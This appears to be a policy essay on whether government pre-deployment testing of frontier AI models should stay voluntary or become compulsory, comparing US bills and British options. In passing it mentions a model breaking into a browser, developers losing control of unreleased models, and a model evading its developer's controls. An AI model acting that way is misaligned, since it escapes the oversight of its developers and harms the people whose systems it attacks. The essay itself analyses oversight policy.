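Voluntary agreements are quicker to make than laws, which can take years. CAISI announced three agreements in one day in May 2026. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill would have given the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme. It went to a Senate committee on 29 September 2025, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), and has not become law.

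Congress's slowness is a good reason to begin with voluntary agreements, but not to rely on them alone. Voluntary access can also end faster than any legislature can act, as AISI found in September when the White House asked developers to hold back new models.

Defenders also argue that cooperation gives testers more technical depth, because a law can force a company to deliver a model but can't easily force its engineers to help explain it. The science is also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, observed that nobody can say when testers have done enough to call a system safe.

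This is a strong argument against writing particular tests or pass marks into law, but a much weaker one against a duty to hand over a model or report known facts. An engineer who has watched a model break into a browser can tell the government about it even if there is no agreed method of measurement.

Another worry is that companies may speak more freely to a partner than to an inspector. American aviation suggests that the two roles can coexist. Airlines must notify accident investigators immediately after a crash, but pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. Anonymity would be harder to protect among a few leading AI developers than among thousands of pilots, because officials could often guess which company had sent a report.

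Agreements are also easier to change than laws. If a new kind of model made today's computing thresholds useless, CAISI could renegotiate in weeks. But legislatures often narrow this advantage by putting a duty in a statute and letting a regulator update the details.

The most practical objection to a law is that developers might do only what it requires. Suppose a developer currently gives AISI a model with reduced safeguards for six weeks, and a new law requires only two weeks with the ordinary version. The company's lawyers might ask why it should do more. This risk seems real, especially for things that are hard to define in law, such as a good explanation of a model's weaknesses. Still, developers would keep most of their present reasons for cooperating, such as skilled testing and a better reputation, and the law would set a minimum, which a voluntary system does not.

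A legal duty might even lead developers to keep their models out of the country. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users, after the government reportedly ordered it to make encrypted data available. Testing a model doesn't weaken the product that customers buy, so a developer would have less reason to withdraw, but much depends on how long testing would delay the release.

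Suppose a model earns $10 million a day worldwide, 4% of it ($400,000) from Britain. Staying out of Britain for a year would cost its developer $146 million. If British testing delayed the launch everywhere by 30 days, the delay would cost $300 million, so leaving would be cheaper. If testing delayed only the British launch, the cost would fall to $12 million. But the developer could then launch in America first, and criminals there could use the model against British hospitals before AISI had finished testing it. The best arrangement for both sides would be access 30 days before the planned launch, which need not delay the launch.

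### The case for compulsion

Under a voluntary system, a company that cooperates takes on costs and risks that its competitors can avoid. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wants independent monitors inside AI companies, and argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation would make them a requirement for every company.

The usual objection to giving all developers the same duties is that small companies can't afford the lawyers and compliance teams that large ones can. Lawmakers can set heavier duties for larger developers, as the original FRONTIER Act did in July. But a small developer with one very dangerous model might then escape the most useful duties, so a law based on size would need a way to cover it.

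A legal requirement would also cover developers that don't want to take part. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote that voluntary transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits. They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, a problem that pre-release testing can easily miss.

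The developers least willing to provide access or report voluntarily may be the hardest to compel. An American law would be difficult to enforce against a Chinese company that has no American office and publishes its weights online. That gap is serious, but it doesn't justify exempting American companies. The law would still be useful if it applied to Meta and xAI as firmly as to Anthropic.

A statute would be more likely to survive a change of government. President Trump ended President Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office, and he could not have repealed an act of Congress that way. However, an administration that disliked a law could enforce it weakly or understaff the responsible office. The July FRONTIER bill offered a partial remedy, since it would have let participating state attorneys general enforce it as well, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan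 (2026).

Finally, a law could penalize refusal. Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense* doubted that the White House's rules could be effective when the process was voluntary. But a penalty works only if it costs more than complying. The July FRONTIER bill capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day. If a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day and complying would delay its launch by 30 days, complying would cost $300 million, while a single violation lasting those 30 days would cost at most $30 million.

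A power to stop a release would be much harder to ignore, but officials could also abuse it. Critics of the June shutdown of Anthropic's models complained of secrecy and possible favouritism. A statute wouldn't automatically prevent either, so it would need to require published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.

### Could Britain enforce a duty on American companies?

Parliament can pass a law that applies to companies abroad, but fines under it can be hard to collect. In October 2025, the communications regulator Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer requests for information under the Online Safety Act. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer said it would not pay.

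OpenAI and Anthropic would find it harder to do the same, because they have British offices and customers. Ministers could fine the local business, restrict sales or refuse public contracts. But these measures would be weakest against a model that a company kept in San Francisco for its own research, and the government might never know it existed.

The US government could also object. American officials opposed Britain's reported order to Apple, and in August 2025 they announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. The press later reported a narrower order limited to British users. If a British law required immediate access while the White House wanted a developer to wait, the developer would probably give more weight to the US government, which can restrict its exports. Britain would then have to negotiate with Washington, as it did in October.

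Britain could enforce a reporting duty somewhat more easily than a duty to provide access. A company can send a report without letting foreign testers use the model, so its own government has less reason to object. The US could still restrict reports containing technical details, but a short statement that a model can now break into hospital networks would raise fewer difficulties.

### Where British politicians stand

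Kanishka Narayan, the UK AI minister, has defended voluntary testing, but he told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (6 August 2026). He also said that AISI already had pre-deployment access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

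That was reasonable evidence that the system was working with those three companies, but not that it worked with everyone, since the list left out Meta and xAI. The evidence was out of date within two months, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first.

In late September, Narayan said that the risks of AI had grown and that countries must strengthen their defences. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) summarised his comments, which Fortune first reported, as meaning that testing was not enough. This is sensible, because hospitals with good backups are safer whether or not AISI has seen a particular model. But defenders also need to know what to prepare for, so better defences don't remove the need for early information.

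A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill that same month. Prime Minister Andy Burnham would rather agree on international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

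Burnham's plan to negotiate internationally before legislating has a practical advantage, because Britain can't easily compel American companies on its own, and similar rules in many countries would give developers less reason to avoid any one of them. However, G20 countries may take all of 2027 to agree, and principles alone wouldn't give AISI a right to see a model. Governments agreed on testing in principle at Bletchley Park in 2023, but Britain still relies on companies' consent. Parliament could prepare a bill during the negotiations, so Britain needn't choose strictly between negotiating and legislating.

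Any British bill would have to define what testers can examine. eWeek pointed out that a duty might cover only the underlying model, or also the agent that a company builds from it with tools, passwords and internet access. The same model can do far more damage as an agent, but if the law covered only the model, a developer could comply without showing AISI the system its customers would use.

### The White House and the developers

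The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's continuing opposition to regulation as an obstacle to agreement in Congress. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

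The administration intervenes more than this suggests, since it has shut down one company's models and helped choose another's first customers. Its supporters could say that this approach lets officials act in an emergency without burdening the whole industry. They also fear that slowing American companies would help China, but that is a stronger argument against long reviews and licences than against a short reporting duty, which would hardly slow anyone down.

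The largest developers say they want a federal law, though not necessarily one that gives the government strong powers. Anthropic privately offered lawmakers a draft bill, and confirmed it had done so after Politico reported it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model evading its developer's controls.

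Anthropic's draft relies on independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Evaluators who find an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. If an assessment took four weeks and the evaluators saw the danger on the second day, they could apparently wait until day 31 to report it. It would be better to start the 72 hours when the evaluators discover the risk.

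Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The draft would also override some state laws. Hashim's criticism of the power to block models seems fair, though a high threshold for blocking would also protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, which Anthropic had recently experienced.

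Smaller companies have different interests. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) described founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week as delighted with the White House's approach. They have reason to fear rules that OpenAI could easily afford to follow, but a law aimed only at the most capable models would not apply to most of them.

### Strengthening the order without compulsion

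The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed improving Executive Order 14409 while keeping it voluntary. Under the order, the NSA both sets the classified standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process can catch the agency's mistakes.

The proposal would have research centres that the government funds but outside organisations run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE, assess the models. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on government money and the Pentagon would choose them, so they might hesitate to contradict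 the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or power company could then see whether it qualified for early access, and officials would find it harder to favour their friends. Both ideas would make the existing process fairer and probably more accurate, but they would not help if a developer declined to submit its model, because the research centres could assess only the models they received.

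### The three proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
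|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who examines models? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What must a model have or meet? | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |

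The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said he wanted "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

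The July bill would have required more reporting than California does. Large developers would have had to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they used only internally. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, notes that three of its four triggers for an incident report didn't require any harm. Losing control of a model would have been enough, so officials wouldn't have needed to show that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had injured anyone. The bill would also have created a public register of large frontier developers, so CAISI would at least have known whom to ask about models in training, even though the register wouldn't have listed those models.

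The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, deals with refusal most directly. A developer that didn't cooperate wouldn't get approval and couldn't lawfully release its model. Hashim and colleagues said the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But the need for approval gives officials leverage only over a company that wants to release a model, so by itself it would do little about a powerful model kept in-house.

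Neither bill would necessarily give CAISI much more access, because private organisations would do the testing. Private testers could build up expertise that the government lacks, and there would be more of them, but they don't normally have the classified knowledge of weapons that makes government testing valuable. CAISI would also learn about problems second-hand, so the bills need firm rules on what testers must pass on and when.

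The SAFE AI Act would change the government's position most. Its evaluators would test models both before the developer used them internally and before release. In the earlier hypothetical timeline, evaluators inside the company would have had ten days to find the dangerous ability before staff started using the model, even if it was never going to be released. The act would also require incident reporting and impose civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

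The main drawback is that most of the act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At AISI's estimated rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold in that time. A simple reporting duty needs fewer staff and less preparation than a corps of evaluators, so Congress could bring it into force sooner.

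None of the proposals is close to becoming law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats will control the next one, which improves the prospects of their bills, but Trump could veto them. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a successful bill would probably need support from either Trump or many Republicans besides Maloy.

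### Designs between voluntary and compulsory

A legislature could require developers to offer access on request. CAISI or AISI, rather than the developer, would choose which models to examine, and the developer could not lawfully refuse. This would impose little burden when officials had no concerns, since they could leave most models alone.

However, officials can't request access to a model they don't know about. A right to request access would work much better if developers also had to notify the government when they began training a model above a certain size, or started using one internally. The law would also need to specify which version testers could have. Otherwise, a company could supply a heavily filtered model that revealed almost nothing about its underlying abilities.

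Another possibility is to make reporting compulsory but keep testing voluntary. A developer would have to tell officials about a dangerous ability within, say, 15 days of finding it, even in a model it never planned to release, but could still decline to hand over the model. This would preserve the cooperative relationship that defenders of voluntary testing value.

Under a reporting duty, officials would have to rely on the developer's measurements, which would be hard to verify. They would still be in a better position than today. If a company reported that its model could attack power stations and then refused a test, ministers would know about the risk and could warn the operators.

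Governments could also keep a **public record of access**. After each major release, AISI and CAISI would publish whether they had received the model beforehand, how long they had it, and which safeguards had been removed. If they hadn't received it beforehand, they would give the reason. An entry might say that a model was released on 1 September but the institute received it on 10 October, because the developer's own government had asked the developer to wait.

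The record would show who takes part. Parliament could see whether the problem was a refusal, another government's request or a lack of testers. Publishing the record only after a model's release would protect commercial plans. Ministers could start it without a new law, although they might need to renegotiate some confidentiality terms. The record would have less effect on a company that didn't mind embarrassment, and none on models that stayed secret.

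Finally, Parliament or Congress could create a **reserve power**. Access would stay voluntary, but a minister could compel a developer that refused. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a general duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. A reserve power over access would be narrower, because it would let officials examine a model without first deciding that it was unsafe.

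Britain has used a similar approach with supermarkets. A 2013 act created an adjudicator to protect their suppliers, but the adjudicator couldn't fine anyone until ministers set a maximum penalty in 2015. For AI, a reserve power would introduce consequences for refusing, where there are none now, and change little for companies that already cooperate.

A power to compel access would have to work quickly. If a developer refused access ten days before launch and a minister needed three weeks to issue an order, the model would be released before the order was issued. The law could require developers to answer a request for access at least 30 days before release, and let an order take effect while the developer appealed.
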